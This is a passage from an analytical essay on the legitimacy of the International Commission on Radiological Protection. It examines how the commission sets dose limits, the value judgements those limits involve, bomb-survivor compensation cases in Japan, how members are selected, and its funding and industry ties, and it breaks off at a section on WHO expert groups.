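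Outsiders can rarely measure an expert body's benefits or integrity directly, so Buchanan and Keohane rely heavily on transparency. If an institution hides its reasoning, outsiders are right to assume that something is wrong, as a buyer would be with a used car that can't be inspected. Buchanan and Keohane ask for public reasons for important decisions, a real chance to reply, and independent groups that know enough to check those reasons. The ICRP publishes its reasons and posts its drafts for comment. Independent checking is less common because few people outside the profession can follow the dose calculations, but the dispute over LNT has at least produced well-informed critics, some of whom think the limits are too strict and others too loose.

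The last requirement is the ongoing consent of democratic states. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that governments might show this consent by periodically reaffirming the treaty that created an institution. The ICRP has no treaty, but states do something similar each time it issues new recommendations, because the old limits stay in national law until a government changes them. The ICRP therefore seems to meet this requirement better than many treaty bodies, provided that governments really have a choice.

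### Consent or dependence

There is good reason to doubt that every country adopts the international radiation limits voluntarily. Buchanan and Keohane note that a weak democratic state can hardly be said to join the WTO voluntarily, because staying out would cost it too much. A country with two hospital physicists and no reactors is in a similar position with radiation limits. It cannot produce its own, and the IAEA's conditions for assisting projects push it towards the international ones. Near-universal adoption may then be better evidence of how few countries have specialists than of how good the ICRP is.

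Not everyone who lives under the limits accepts them. *Negotiating Radiation Protection in the Nuclear Age* (2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pittsburgh Press, covers bomb survivors, atomic veterans and workers who used their own experience of exposure to challenge powerful institutions and their standards. When Serwer writes that the ICRP has "universal legitimacy", he can only mean that it is seen as legitimate, and mostly by governments.

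His defenders can point out that states are free to refuse, and that some have. The United States refused in the 1990s and may do so again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its radiation rules, and Peace Magazine's *Radiation Protection*, an article critical of the order, warns that complying would put the country in conflict with the ICRP. But the United States has its own laboratories, epidemiologists and regulators, so its refusals do not show that Malawi or Laos could refuse.

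A government's acceptance of the advice should count in the experts' favour only if the government could have withheld it. Britain's 2009 review is stronger evidence than dozens of unexamined adoptions because the reviewers had the skill to disagree and did so on cataracts. Their support for most of the other recommendations is modest evidence that informed readers find the advice sound, though the British agency had ties to the ICRP.

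Countries that cannot do such a review would realistically have to depend on someone else if they did not depend on the ICRP. This already happens with medicines, where no international body recommends which new drugs countries should approve. The United States accounts for about 49% of the world market and Europe for about 24%, and Serwer observes that most other countries follow American and European regulators. Those regulators answer to their own governments and have no duty to consider patients in Malawi. A small country is probably better off borrowing its radiation limits from a commission that at least sets out to advise everyone.

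That reply would be stronger if small countries had more people on the commission. The ICRP's experts come from around 40 countries, so roughly 150 UN members have none. Serwer acknowledges that many parts of the world lack representation but says this has not undermined the ICRP's authority. Yet a country that cannot realistically refuse a limit has more reason to want a part in writing it, and by Serwer's own account, adding members from more countries has not harmed the ICRP.

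## The objection that tolerable risk is not a scientific finding

Critics argue that the ICRP's limits cannot follow from the data alone, because every limit rests on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable as well as an estimate of the risk. If the data were enough, any competent panel would arrive at the same figures, and it would matter little who sat on the ICRP. On this view, a committee that publishes a limit makes a political decision for everyone who lives under it.

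Suppose two countries both accept that a dose of 1 mSv causes cancer in about 5 of every 100,000 people exposed. One runs many reactors and sets a public limit of 1 mSv a year, while the other has none and sets a limit of 0.2 mSv. Neither has made a scientific mistake, and further study of the atomic bomb survivors would not settle their disagreement, which is about what nuclear electricity is worth. Kanetake points out that the people who benefit from a power station may not be those most at risk from it. A limit therefore also determines how much risk one group may impose on another, and she thinks governments, workers and the public should help set it.

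The ICRP openly acknowledges its value judgements today, and it had already conceded the main point in 1959, when it wrote that limiting exposure involves "a compromise between deleterious effects and social benefits". In its 1962 revision, it defended one limit by arguing that the burden on society would be tolerable in view of the benefits expected from atomic energy, which was as much a forecast about energy policy as a medical opinion.

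The ICRP has also changed its view of what matters most, and no measurement required it to. Kanetake, following a history of the commission that Clarke co-wrote, reports that the ICRP first gave more weight to the benefit to society and later, especially from 1990, to protecting each individual. On the earlier view, cheap electricity for millions can outweigh a small risk to the people living near a reactor, whereas on the later one nobody should have to bear more than a certain level of risk, however many others gain. Moral philosophers have argued over that choice for centuries, and epidemiologists have no special insight into it. The 1990 recommendations combined this shift with a much higher risk estimate, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the lower limit for workers.

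Experts might still be the right people to choose a limit if they were better than others at making the value judgement. The case for Sievert's mixed commission was that its members knew what people would have to give up under a tighter limit. That knowledge helps in choosing a limit, but it doesn't show how much people should value the added safety, and radiologists and reactor engineers may value the uses of radiation more than most people do.

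### One glass of water, two standards

WHO's drinking-water guidelines use a lifetime risk of one in 100,000 as the benchmark for many cancer-causing chemicals, but for radioactivity they use a screening dose of 0.1 mSv from a year's drinking. Comparing the two requires converting the dose into a risk. The ICRP's 2007 estimate for the whole population is about 5.5 cancers per 100 people per sievert, a figure that gives less weight to cancers people usually survive. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), 0.1 mSv then adds a risk of 5.5 in a million for each year of drinking. Over 70 years, the risk comes to about 3.9 in 10,000, or 39 times the benchmark for chemicals. With the rounder figure of 5 in 100, the ratio is 35.

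| Dose each year | Extra cancers per 100,000 people over 70 years | What the dose represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 mSv | 1 | The dose that would match WHO's benchmark for chemicals |
| 0.1 mSv | 39 | WHO's screening dose for drinking water |
| 1 mSv | 385 | The ICRP's limit for the public |

WHO gives reasons for accepting the higher figure. In some regions, people receive about ten times the world average dose of natural radiation, or roughly 24 mSv a year, and long-term studies have not detected any increase in ill-health. WHO's screening levels are also not mandatory limits. A supplier whose water exceeds them should investigate, but the water may still be safe to drink.

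The comparison with natural radiation is hard to reconcile with the risk estimate. Receiving 24 mSv a year for 70 years adds up to nearly 1.7 sieverts, which under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model adds about 9 cancers per 100 people, enough for a good study to find. If people really live with such doses unharmed, the estimate is too high for exposure spread over a lifetime, and the gap between the two standards is smaller than it looks. If the estimate is right, natural radiation harms people, and an extra 0.1 mSv adds a little more harm. The point about screening doesn't explain the gap either, since WHO's values for chemicals are also advisory.

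A practical reason is more convincing. To match the chemical benchmark, WHO would have to set its guideline dose at about a thousandth of the dose people receive from nature. Many wells would probably fail, because rock releases small amounts of uranium and radium into groundwater. WHO makes a similar allowance for arsenic, another natural contaminant. Its guideline value is provisional partly because suppliers find lower concentrations hard to achieve.

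The gap therefore does not prove that either standard is wrong. The evidence also differs, since much of what is known about chemicals comes from animals given high doses, while the radiation estimate comes mainly from people. WHO's method for chemicals also deliberately errs towards overstating the risk. But the two standards depend on judgment as well as on toxicology and radiation biology. WHO's experts decided that practicality and the comparison with nature should count for more with radium than with most chemicals, and another group could reasonably have decided otherwise.

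### The bomb survivors in court

Kanetake says standards like these have a "dual vulnerability". They are scientifically vulnerable because experts have to give a firm figure where the evidence is uncertain, so other scientists can always challenge it. They are politically vulnerable because they lack public input, a fault she finds in radiation standards generally. In the Japanese cases she mainly criticises the government, which she accuses of ignoring both weaknesses and presenting the figures as settled science.

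Her longest example is the allowance of about 1,200 dollars a month that Japan pays to certified survivors of the atomic bombs. Under the 1994 rules, an applicant with leukaemia or lung cancer needed an estimated dose above 5 rad, and one with a cataract needed more than 10 rad. The dose estimates came from a model called Dosimetry System 1986 (DS86).

One applicant, in the *Matsuya* case, was 2.45 kilometres from the Nagasaki explosion. Flying debris hit her head, the wound healed slowly, and the right side of her body became partly paralysed. Her estimated dose under DS86 was between 2 and 3 rad, below the threshold for her condition. In July 2000 Japan's Supreme Court ruled in her favour. The court accepted that DS86 was a good system, but held that it left some things unexplained and that officials could not apply it and the thresholds automatically. It found that the radiation could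 have made her injury worse.

The ministry replied in 2001 with a more elaborate calculation. For cancers it introduced the "probability of causation", the chance that radiation caused a person's illness. If the probability was above 50%, officials would presume that the bomb was responsible. If it was below 10%, they would presume that it was not, and they would consider the cases in between individually. A man who was ten years old when the bomb fell, received 43 rad and later developed stomach cancer would have a probability of about 3.5%, so the ministry would probably turn him down.

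The 3.5% figure is a scientific estimate that, among 1,000 men with the same history, about 35 got cancer because of the bomb, though no doctor can tell which ones. The ministry would wrong those 35 if it refused everyone, and would pay 965 people whose cancer had another cause if it accepted everyone. The 10% cut-off depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse, and physicists and epidemiologists have no better claim to make that judgment than the legislators who created the allowance.

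The survivors also objected on scientific grounds that DS86 mainly measured the radiation from the explosion itself, while many of them had walked through contaminated ruins or swallowed and breathed in radioactive material. One of them, a Ms Ohe, entered Hiroshima at 16, thirteen days after the bombing. She spent a week helping survivors and disposing of bodies at a school 350 metres from the centre of the explosion, and drank the tap water. She suffered diarrhoea and hair loss soon afterwards, and a series of cancers from her late thirties. The ministry estimated the dose from her stay in the city as zero and refused her twice.

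Survivors began suing in April 2003, eventually 306 of them in 17 district courts. In an earlier case, the government had argued that DS86 was a basis for the ICRP's standards and was said to be the best system in the world, but the judges were not persuaded. In May 2006 the Osaka District Court overturned the refusals for all nine plaintiffs before it. The Tokyo District Court held in 2007 that DS86 could underestimate the doses of people who had been farther from the explosion or had arrived later. In 2009 the Tokyo High Court criticized the ministry for demanding so much scientific proof that it lost sight of the law's purpose, which was to help ageing survivors.

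By then the ministry had changed its criteria. Under the rules of March 2008, it generally certifies survivors with cancer or leukaemia if they were within about 3.5 kilometres of the explosion, came within 2 kilometres during the first 100 hours, or stayed that close for at least a week over the following days. It assesses other applicants individually, considering their medical history and way of life as well as their dose. Before the collective lawsuits the ministry had certified 0.88% of registered survivors; by March 2014 the figure was about 4.5%, or 8,793 people. Kanetake attributes the increase to the lawsuits, which changed the criteria and encouraged more survivors to apply.

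The increase doesn't prove that the old dose estimates were wrong. The 1 rad that officials assumed at 2.5 kilometres in Hiroshima is about 10 mSv. On the ICRP's average estimate, that dose would cause only about one in 400 fatal cancers among people who were there. Even if the true doses were several times higher, most of the cancers that now qualify at that distance would have occurred anyway. The new rules are generous because judges and politicians decided to give elderly survivors the benefit of the doubt, which is a good reason for paying them. The case is about compensation rather than dose limits, but it shows that judges without training in physics could tell the ministry's science from its policy.

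### Bodies with two kinds of authority

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can always find the point where science ends and policy begins. Perez and Snir (2013), in *Global Environmental Risk Governance under Conditions of Scientific Uncertainty*, observe that regulators ask scientists for answers even when the evidence is insufficient, and that scientists then have to use judgement to extrapolate from their results. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is a good example, because its defenders recommend it partly as prudent, and prudence is an attitude to risk. The estimate of harm therefore contains some of the judgement that critics object to in the limit. This gives critics more to object to, but it also makes it harder to carry out their usual remedy of leaving the estimate to scientists and the limit to politicians.

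Ayal, Hareuveny and Perez (2013), in *Science, Politics and Transnational Regulation*, use the term "regulatory scientific institutions" for organisations that claim both to know the truth about a hazard and to have the authority to tell governments what to do about it. These claims are in tension because scientists normally reach agreement through uncoordinated research and criticism, with nobody having the last word, while regulators want a single authoritative answer.

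One case is the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which recommends limits for the weaker kind of radiation given off by power lines and mobile phone masts. Its members elect their own colleagues, as do those of the ICRP, a separate body. They try to adopt guidelines by consensus and, failing that, by a three-quarters majority. This is a sensible way to issue a document, but it cannot establish whether power lines cause cancer. The process at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is more political. Government delegates approve its summaries by consensus, although by custom they cannot change the text without the agreement of the scientists who wrote the chapter. The IPCC also grades its confidence in its findings, whereas ICNIRP recognises only risks that it considers well established.

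ICNIRP's exposure limits show how much policy can enter a number that experts regard as purely scientific. According to *Not Entirely Reliable* (Doménech Pascual, 2013), the commission describes itself as relying on "established scientific principles only". For its 1998 guidelines, it took the exposure at which harm was established and divided it by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. ICNIRP admitted that it lacked the information to choose these safety factors rigorously. Most European governments nevertheless copied the resulting limits.

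The choice of which evidence to count matters even more. Several studies found that children exposed at home for long periods to magnetic fields of 0.3 to 0.4 microtesla had about twice the usual risk of leukaemia. ICNIRP's limit for the public was 100 microtesla. The commission attributed the finding to some combination of biased selection of subjects, other causes and chance, and noted that nobody had identified a mechanism or confirmed the effect in the laboratory. In 2010 it raised the limit to 200 microtesla. Its scientific doubts were reasonable, but whether to protect children from a suspected but unproven harm is a policy question, and ICNIRP answered it by counting only established effects.

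Governments increasingly departed from ICNIRP's limits. By 2008, 11 of 28 European countries had stricter ones, in some cases a thousand times lower. Doménech Pascual thinks that elected authorities are better placed than private scientists to manage such risks, because politicians who want to stay in office must consider what most voters want. This argument is less persuasive about results than about incentives, because a politician can also win votes by lowering a limit on phone masts that frighten people but do them no harm.

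In a later study, *The hybrid legal-scientific dynamic of transnational scientific institutions*, Perez (2015) presents the mixture of scientific and rule-making authority as an inventive solution. Governments want certainty from scientists, and few international bodies can make binding rules, so an organisation that offers both expert knowledge and ready-made rules fills a gap. His cases are the IPCC, ICNIRP and the European Committee of Homeopaths. Most scientists reject homeopathy, so the last case shows that an organisation can take on much of the form of an expert standard-setter without sound science behind it. Governments that copy a limit therefore need some way to judge the science as well as the institution.

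Meyer (2013), in *Epistemic Institutions and Epistemic Cooperation in International Environmental Governance*, argues that whether scientific advisers should be independent of rule-makers depends on the problem. Independent advisers work well for ionising radiation, because better information is enough to make a country protect its own people. Better information about the climate does not remove each country's temptation to leave the cost to others, so he sees a case for closer control by the rule-making body there. His reasoning supports keeping the assessment of radiation risks separate from bargaining between governments. The ICRP's independence from governments fits this, but the ICRP also recommends the limits, so it does not keep assessment and rule-making apart.

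### The ICRP's answers

The ICRP's defenders can accept most of this and still think it does its job properly. They can argue that it makes its value judgements openly. *Ethical Foundations of the System of Radiological Protection* (Publication 138), which the ICRP published in 2018, names four core values: doing good while avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity. It adds that accountability, transparency and the inclusion of affected people should govern how decisions are made.

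The ICRP's account of its values helps critics, who can now say which value they think it has neglected, but it doesn't settle the numbers. Prudence favours a lower limit, while doing good sometimes favours a higher one, for example if a stricter rule would close a plant that supplies a town's electricity. The four values cannot explain why the public limit should be 1 mSv rather than 0.5 or 2. Someone has to weigh them against each other, and stating them doesn't give the commission's members a special right to do so.

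The ICRP can also answer that it does not make the decision. Its 1959 recommendations state that the balance of risks and benefits will vary between countries and that "the final decision rests with each country". American regulators decided for themselves when they kept their own limit for workers after 1990. If every government did this, the objection would be much weaker, because the ICRP's limit would be one opinion among several. In practice governments often use the advice to shield their decisions from criticism. Japan's government did so after the Fukushima accident, when it took 20 mSv a year, the top of the ICRP's band for people living with contamination, as its upper level for using schools and playgrounds.

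Perez (2014) places the duty on the officials who receive the advice in *Regulatory decision-making in the context of uncertain standards*, a short response to an earlier post by Kanetake. He thinks they need the courage to justify their choice morally, admit how much they do not know and take responsibility for the result, and he doubts that cost-benefit analysis can spare them this. This is a fair demand of a large ministry with its own specialists, but a small country that has copied its limits from international standards may have nobody who can explain the choice.

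A default number also helps a country debate its limits. Without one, officials could defend almost any level of exposure, and citizens would have no standard to hold them to. The 1 mSv limit in Japanese law, which came from the ICRP's 1990 recommendations, served this purpose after Fukushima. In May 2011, after protests, the education ministry kept its interim level but announced that it would aim to bring pupils' doses down to 1 mSv or less. A lawsuit was less successful. In June, 14 children from the city of Koriyama asked a court to order schooling in places where their yearly dose would stay below the limit. They lost, at first instance and on appeal, because the courts saw no imminent danger or duty to evacuate.

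A default can also narrow the debate it starts. Doménech Pascual describes anchoring, a bias in which people adjust too little from a figure they have been given, and notes that it affects experts and laypeople alike. A parliament that starts from 1 mSv may consider 0.5 or 2, but it is unlikely to ask whether the public limit should resemble WHO's standard for chemicals, which is hundreds of times stricter on the same arithmetic. The ICRP could weaken this effect by publishing the estimated risk and cost at several possible limits alongside the one it recommends. Ministers would then have the science they need but could not claim that it had determined the limit.

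## Self-selection, funding and industry ties at the ICRP

If a limit depends partly on values, it matters whose values they are. Opponents of nuclear power say that the ICRP's members lean towards the industry. In a short entry titled *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American anti-nuclear group, calls the commission a "self-appointed, pronuclear advocacy organization" whose advice countries often turn into enforceable rules.

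Other critics complain that the same people regulate radiation, use it and advise on it. A physicist may work for a national regulator, join an ICRP task group, help draft a limit and then advise her own agency to adopt it. Her colleagues there may work in hospitals, laboratories or power stations. Even if they are all honest, the limit can come out looser than outsiders would choose, because they all regard radiation as useful and are used to working with it.

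### How members are chosen

Every four years, the sitting members of the Main Commission elect the members for the next term. Before the 2025–2029 term, ICRP announced on its website that it would accept "nomination packages". This let people outside the commission learn of the vacancies, but they could not vote.

ICRP announced the result in April 2025. Eight of the thirteen members were already on the Main Commission, and five were new to it: David Sutton, Nobuhiko Ban, Nicole Martinez, Eduardo Gallego and Makoto Hosono. ICRP (2025), the annual report for 2024, lists each of the five as a member of one of ICRP's four committees during the previous term, so all thirteen had already worked inside the organisation.

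Members can serve for a long time. Open Charities' *The International Commission on Radiological Protection*, a page of public data on the charity, lists when each trustee took office. Werner Rühm, the chair, has been a trustee since the charity was registered in its present form in March 2016, and four others have served since July 2017. If they complete the current term, Rühm will have served more than thirteen years and the other four will have served twelve.

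The committees change faster. A comparison of the names in the last two annual reports shows that 28 of the people now filling the 72 committee places were not on any committee in 2024. Turnover was greatest on the committees for medicine and for the application of the ICRP's advice, where half the members are new.

Self-selection is common in science. National academies elect their own members, and most people would trust physicists over a minister to recognise a good physicist. Self-selection also protects the ICRP from governments that might want to appoint supporters of a new reactor programme. But unlike most academies, which hand out honours, the ICRP writes limits that other people have to live under. A candidate who thinks the whole approach is wrong, in either direction, has to win the votes of people who have spent years developing it. NIRS is right that the commission is self-appointed,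 and the ICRP itself calls its board self-perpetuating.

### Where members come from

The table below counts members by the country the ICRP gives for each. It treats Russia as part of Europe and the United Arab Emirates as part of Asia. The chairs of the four committees also sit on the Main Commission, so they appear in both 2025–2029 columns.

| Region | Main Commission, 2021–2025 | Main Commission, 2025–2029 | Four committees, 2025–2029 |
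|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7 | 8 | 39 |
| Asia | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| North America | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 72 |

Africa, which has more than fifty countries, has no members on the Main Commission or any committee. At the end of 2024, the ICRP counted 5 members in Africa and 179 in Europe across the whole organization, including the task groups but not the mentees, who are early-career scientists attached to those groups. The Main Commission has one woman, Martinez, down from two in the previous commission.

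The thirteen current members come from ten countries, all of which have generated nuclear power, although Germany has since closed its reactors. Only about thirty countries operate reactors. The previous commission had a member from a country without nuclear power stations, Gillian Hirth of Australia, who left in June 2025. One innocent explanation is that countries with reactors train and employ more radiation specialists. Still, no current member comes from a country that has considered nuclear power and done without it, or from one that might face fallout from a neighbour's accident without ever having had the electricity.

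Members' employers would be a more direct test of industry influence, but the ICRP's latest annual report lists members by country, not employer. According to photo captions, Rühm works at the BfS, Germany's federal office for radiation protection, and Martinez at Clemson University in South Carolina. The vice-chair, Simon Bouffler, helped write the British radiation agency's 2009 review of the ICRP's recommendations and became a trustee eight years later. Two of the three come from government agencies and one from a university. None of those employers runs reactors, but three people are too few to draw conclusions about the other ten.

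Bouffler's career supports the complaint about regulators and advisers. The people able to check the ICRP's work for a government are largely the people it recruits from. A reviewer may hope to join the commission or already have friends on it, so a ministry will have trouble getting a detached opinion.

### Who pays

The ICRP is very small for an organisation with so much influence. Open Charities lists an income of £690,027 in 2024 and five employees. The charity spent more than it received in each of the three years to 2024, and its funds fell from about 1.08 million to 825,000 Canadian dollars, the currency of its accounts. The remaining funds would cover about seven and a half months of spending at the 2024 rate, so the ICRP can't ignore its donors for long.

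Its income in 2022 was 1,000,498 Canadian dollars. Grants made up 76% of that and royalties, mostly a return on its publications, another 15%. The rest was mainly small donations and free services and facilities worth 54,900 dollars. The grants came from 30 donors, which fall into these groups:

| Source of grants, 2022 | Canadian dollars | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Government ministries, regulators and public institutes | 455,601 | 60% |
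| Nuclear companies and their trade associations | 84,279 | 11% |
| IAEA | 64,522 | 8% |
| Japan NUS, a consulting company | 63,649 | 8% |
| Professional societies for radiation protection | 57,962 | 8% |
| Andra, the French radioactive waste agency | 20,139 | 3% |
| Others | 14,591 | 2% |

The industry's share depends on which organisations are counted as industry. The companies in the second row are Bruce Power and Ontario Power Generation, which run reactors in Canada, the uranium producer Cameco and the equipment maker BWXT Canada. The trade associations are the World Nuclear Association and the US Nuclear Energy Institute. The companies and associations together gave 11% of the grants. Japan NUS does consulting work for the nuclear sector, among others, and Andra is a public body that exists because of nuclear waste. Adding both brings the share to 22%.

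The share also varies from year to year. In 2021 the Nuclear Energy Institute was the only donor in the second group, and it gave 6,384 dollars, less than 1% of the grants. The Canadian companies all appeared as donors in 2022, possibly because the ICRP held its symposium in Vancouver that year.

The largest donor by far was Germany's environment ministry, which gave 161,327 dollars, about a fifth of all grants. Germany was then closing its last reactors, so its government would be unlikely to sponsor a nuclear lobby. The ministry is also connected to the ICRP through one of its agencies, the BfS, where Rühm now works. The second-largest donor was the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates, which later hosted the ICRP's 2025 symposium in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates opened their first nuclear power station in 2020 and own it through a state company, so some government donors do have an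 interest in nuclear power.

Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a multi-year agreement under which Canada's nuclear regulator supports the ICRP's yearly activities. The Canadian, Swedish, Spanish, Swiss and Australian radiation regulators all gave money in 2022. The donor list is fairly strong evidence that regulators help pay for the advice they later apply, but weak evidence that industry controls the ICRP. A regulator usually wants limits it can enforce without constant disputes, which may favour limits that existing hospitals and power stations can meet. But a regulator also takes much of the blame after an accident, so it has a reason to be careful.

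The ICRP's cash income also understates the support it receives. Its trustees were unpaid in 2021 and 2022, and it encourages elected members to get their travel costs from their employers or the organisations hosting the meetings, with a modest budget for those who can't. If each of its 350 or so experts gave ten working days a year, they would contribute 3,500 days, about as much as sixteen full-time staff. Employers pay for most of that time, and it must be worth more than any grant. A small hospital in a poor country usually can't afford to lend staff this way, as a wealthy agency or company can, so the arrangement also helps to explain the regional imbalance.

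ICRP states on its supporters page that contributions "do not influence our membership or the programme of work". That may well be true, and a donation of 2,500 or even 37,500 dollars would be unlikely to change a dose limit. Industry is more likely to gain influence through regular contact, because people who meet frequently come to share a view of what is practical.

### Contact with industry

The ICRP held an online workshop with the World Nuclear Association in October 2024 and another, in person, at McMaster University in Ontario in September 2025. Both concerned how the system of protection could support sustainable development, and the second had "Practicality and Alignment" in its title. The ICRP is now revising its whole system for the next set of general recommendations, so the industry could explain its difficulties to the people doing the revising while the text was still open.

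ICRP lists fifteen events for 2025. Several had hosts or partners, including the IAEA, the Chinese Society for Radiation Protection and the Emirati regulator, but no host or partner was a patients' group, an environmental group or an association of people exposed to radiation. Many of the other events were free online workshops that anyone could join, but listening to a webinar is a weaker form of contact than organising a meeting.

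The ICRP also has formal relations with 36 outside organisations. Their representatives regularly advise the Main Commission and attend committee meetings, and people from these organisations may join task groups or review drafts. They include WHO and two technical committees of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical products. One committee covers medical equipment and the other covers nuclear instruments. Scanner makers know things that the ICRP needs to know, but they also have an interest in how often hospitals use their machines.

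The word "advocacy" fits the ICRP less well. Its stated objective is an appropriate level of protection "without unduly limiting the individual or societal benefits" of activities involving radiation. This assumes that the activities have benefits, which an opponent of nuclear power might dispute for reactors, though few people would for X-rays. Of the 31 task groups at work at the end of 2025, seven dealt with medicine or biomedical research, including scans, radiotherapy and drugs given to pregnant women. One dealt with the disposal of nuclear waste and another with sites contaminated by past industrial, military and nuclear activities. None dealt with the routine running of power stations. If the ICRP leans towards the users of radiation, those users include hospitals at least as much as electricity companies.

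### Members and critics who wanted stricter limits

The ICRP's treatment of people who disagreed with it is a better test of bias than a list of its donors. Between 1965 and 1990 the ICRP considerably tightened its limits for workers and the public, though for much of that period its members thought the existing limits were adequate and perhaps too strict.

In 1956 the pathologist Shields Warren published evidence that doctors who worked with radiation died younger than others. ICRP members asked questions about his paper at a meeting that October but did not change their recommendations. In August 1962 the geneticist Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, wrote to every member of the Main Commission to warn that the limits for the public might be weakened.

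The best-known dissenter inside the commission was Karl Morgan, who ran radiation protection at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He sent the commission detailed comments on its drafts in the 1960s and pressed for stricter limits. He also took his concerns to the US Congress in 1968, when it was considering a radiation safety law. The Main Commission later voted him off and made him an emeritus member.

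Critics see the vote as punishment, and they may be right, but the vote alone doesn't prove it. Morgan had been on the commission since 1950, and emeritus status is a polite way to retire a long-serving member. He was still writing to the ICRP's secretary in 1975. The episode does show that the commission could remove its most prominent internal critic without explaining itself to anyone outside. In court cases in the 1980s, Morgan appeared on the opposite side from Lauriston Taylor, a founding member of the ICRP and for decades the head of the American committee on radiation limits.

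John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were outside critics, though they worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which the US Atomic Energy Commission funded. In November 1969 they told a Senate subcommittee that the federal guideline for the population's radiation exposure, an average of 1.7 mSv a year, was dangerously high. They calculated that if every American received that much, about 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year.

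Gofman and Tamplin's figure can be checked against later estimates. The United States had about 200 million people, so an average of 1.7 mSv each per year comes to 340,000 sieverts in total. That would cause about 3,400 deaths a year at the ICRP's 1977 risk estimate of 1% per sievert, and 17,000 at its 1990 estimate of 5%. Judged by the 1990 estimate, Gofman and Tamplin's figure was too high by a factor of about two, and the ICRP's own 1977 figure was too low by a factor of five.

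Two critics whom the profession treated as a nuisance estimated the danger of the permitted dose more accurately than the commission did eight years later. This doesn't show that their method was sound, since a poor argument can produce a fair estimate. It also doesn't mean that 32,000 people were dying, because actual exposure from reactors was a tiny fraction of what the guideline allowed.

The profession treated Gofman and Tamplin as a nuisance. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Taylor for a response and then wrote directly to the ICRP. Taylor complained to a colleague, "As you can see I am not very happy." In March 1970 Gofman and Tamplin sent the ICRP's members what they called an earnest request for cooperation. A year later an ad hoc group on Taylor's American committee produced a report that defended the existing limits, though the committee never officially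 published it. Tamplin had himself earlier declined an invitation to join one of the committee's panels, which Taylor later called a "lucky break".

In June 1971, before the advisers acted, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed much tighter rules for releases from power stations, and Taylor later testified in favour of them. About eighteen months of pressure from protesters, senators and the press had achieved what scientific argument within the ICRP had not.

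An expert body has to turn some people away, and some outsiders deserved their rejection. Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed in 1969 that fallout from weapons tests had killed very large numbers of infants. Specialists in Britain and Scandinavia were willing to hear him out at first, but most soon concluded that his statistics did not support this. In 1970, though, it was not easy to see that his claims were weaker than Gofman's without working through both men's calculations.

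### An old limit with a new justification

In the early 1970s the ICRP set out to give its limit for workers a firmer basis. A task group under the Argentine scientist Dan Beninson compared the risk from radiation with the risks people accepted in other jobs. The plan was to find a tolerable level of risk first and then work out the corresponding dose. In a letter of October 1974, David Sowby, the ICRP's secretary, wrote that the resulting limit for whole-body exposure "exactly equals the one we have had for the past two decades".

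Sowby thought this was a happy coincidence. A sceptic would suspect that the members had, perhaps without realising it, chosen comparisons that gave the number they already had. The risk estimate was very uncertain, as its later fivefold increase confirmed, so a method that started from it could have led to many different limits, and an exact match was unlikely unless somebody was aiming for it. In 1977 the commission kept the limit of 50 mSv a year, and several members resisted proposals to lower it.

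Complaints continued, and in November 1979 Edward Radford, an epidemiologist who led a major American review of radiation risks, sent the ICRP a scathing critique. The evidence that finally led the ICRP to cut the limit to 20 mSv in 1990 came from the atomic bomb survivors. Scientists had begun to recalculate the survivors' doses, and the impetus came from Livermore, the laboratory where Gofman and Tamplin had worked.

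Industry capture could explain the delay, during which some workers received high doses. So could professionals' reluctance to admit that the rules they had worked under, and applied to their own staff, were too loose. A captured commission would have found reasons to keep the 50 mSv limit once the evidence changed, because nuclear operators had nothing to gain from a limit 60% lower. The ICRP instead cut it, despite earlier objections from some of its own members, which fits professional caution better than control by industry.

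### The ICRP's replies

The ICRP's first answer is that its members serve as individuals, whom it describes as independent experts and volunteers, so a member from a regulator does not vote on that regulator's instructions. Being unpaid removes one obvious motive for pleasing a sponsor, but no rule could remove the outlook that people acquire in twenty years at an agency or a hospital. The ICRP has also had a code of ethics since 2014 and adopted a new one in 2024. But the trustees are the charity's only members, so the other twelve would normally hear a complaint about one of them, however well the code is written.

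A better reply is that hardly anyone else has the expertise. People learn to calculate the dose from a swallowed isotope because a hospital, regulator, weapons laboratory or power company needs them to. A commission that barred everyone with such an employer could not do the work. This argument is good for dose calculations, which take up most of the ICRP's time, but much weaker for choosing a limit, which requires no skill with isotopes. Cancer epidemiologists who study other hazards, statisticians, trade unionists from exposed workplaces and lawyers who handle compensation claims could all contribute to that decision, and none of them depends on the radiation business for a living.

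The ICRP is bringing in new people through a mentorship scheme, which Bouffler manages. Of the 68 mentees at the end of 2024, 24 were in Asia, 21 in Europe and four in Africa. Europe had 31% of the mentees, compared with half of the full members. If the ICRP promotes mentees as it has promoted its committee members, the commission's membership could be rather different by the late 2030s. But they will have learned the subject from the current members, so the scheme will widen the range of countries represented more than the range of opinions.

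The ICRP could go further by letting an outside body, such as WHO or UNSCEAR, fill three of its thirteen seats. NIRS could then no longer call the whole commission self-appointed, though different members might not set different limits. The members would give up some of the independence they chose to protect in 1952, but not much, because they would still control ten of the thirteen votes.

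## Industry ties and conflict-of-interest rules in WHO expert groups

The ICRP's members elect their successors, whereas WHO's permanent staff, known as the secretariat, choose the experts who write its numbers, following written rules on conflicts of interest. This should weaken the complaint that insiders appoint insiders, if the staff apply the rules well and outsiders can see enough to check.

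### How WHO chooses its experts

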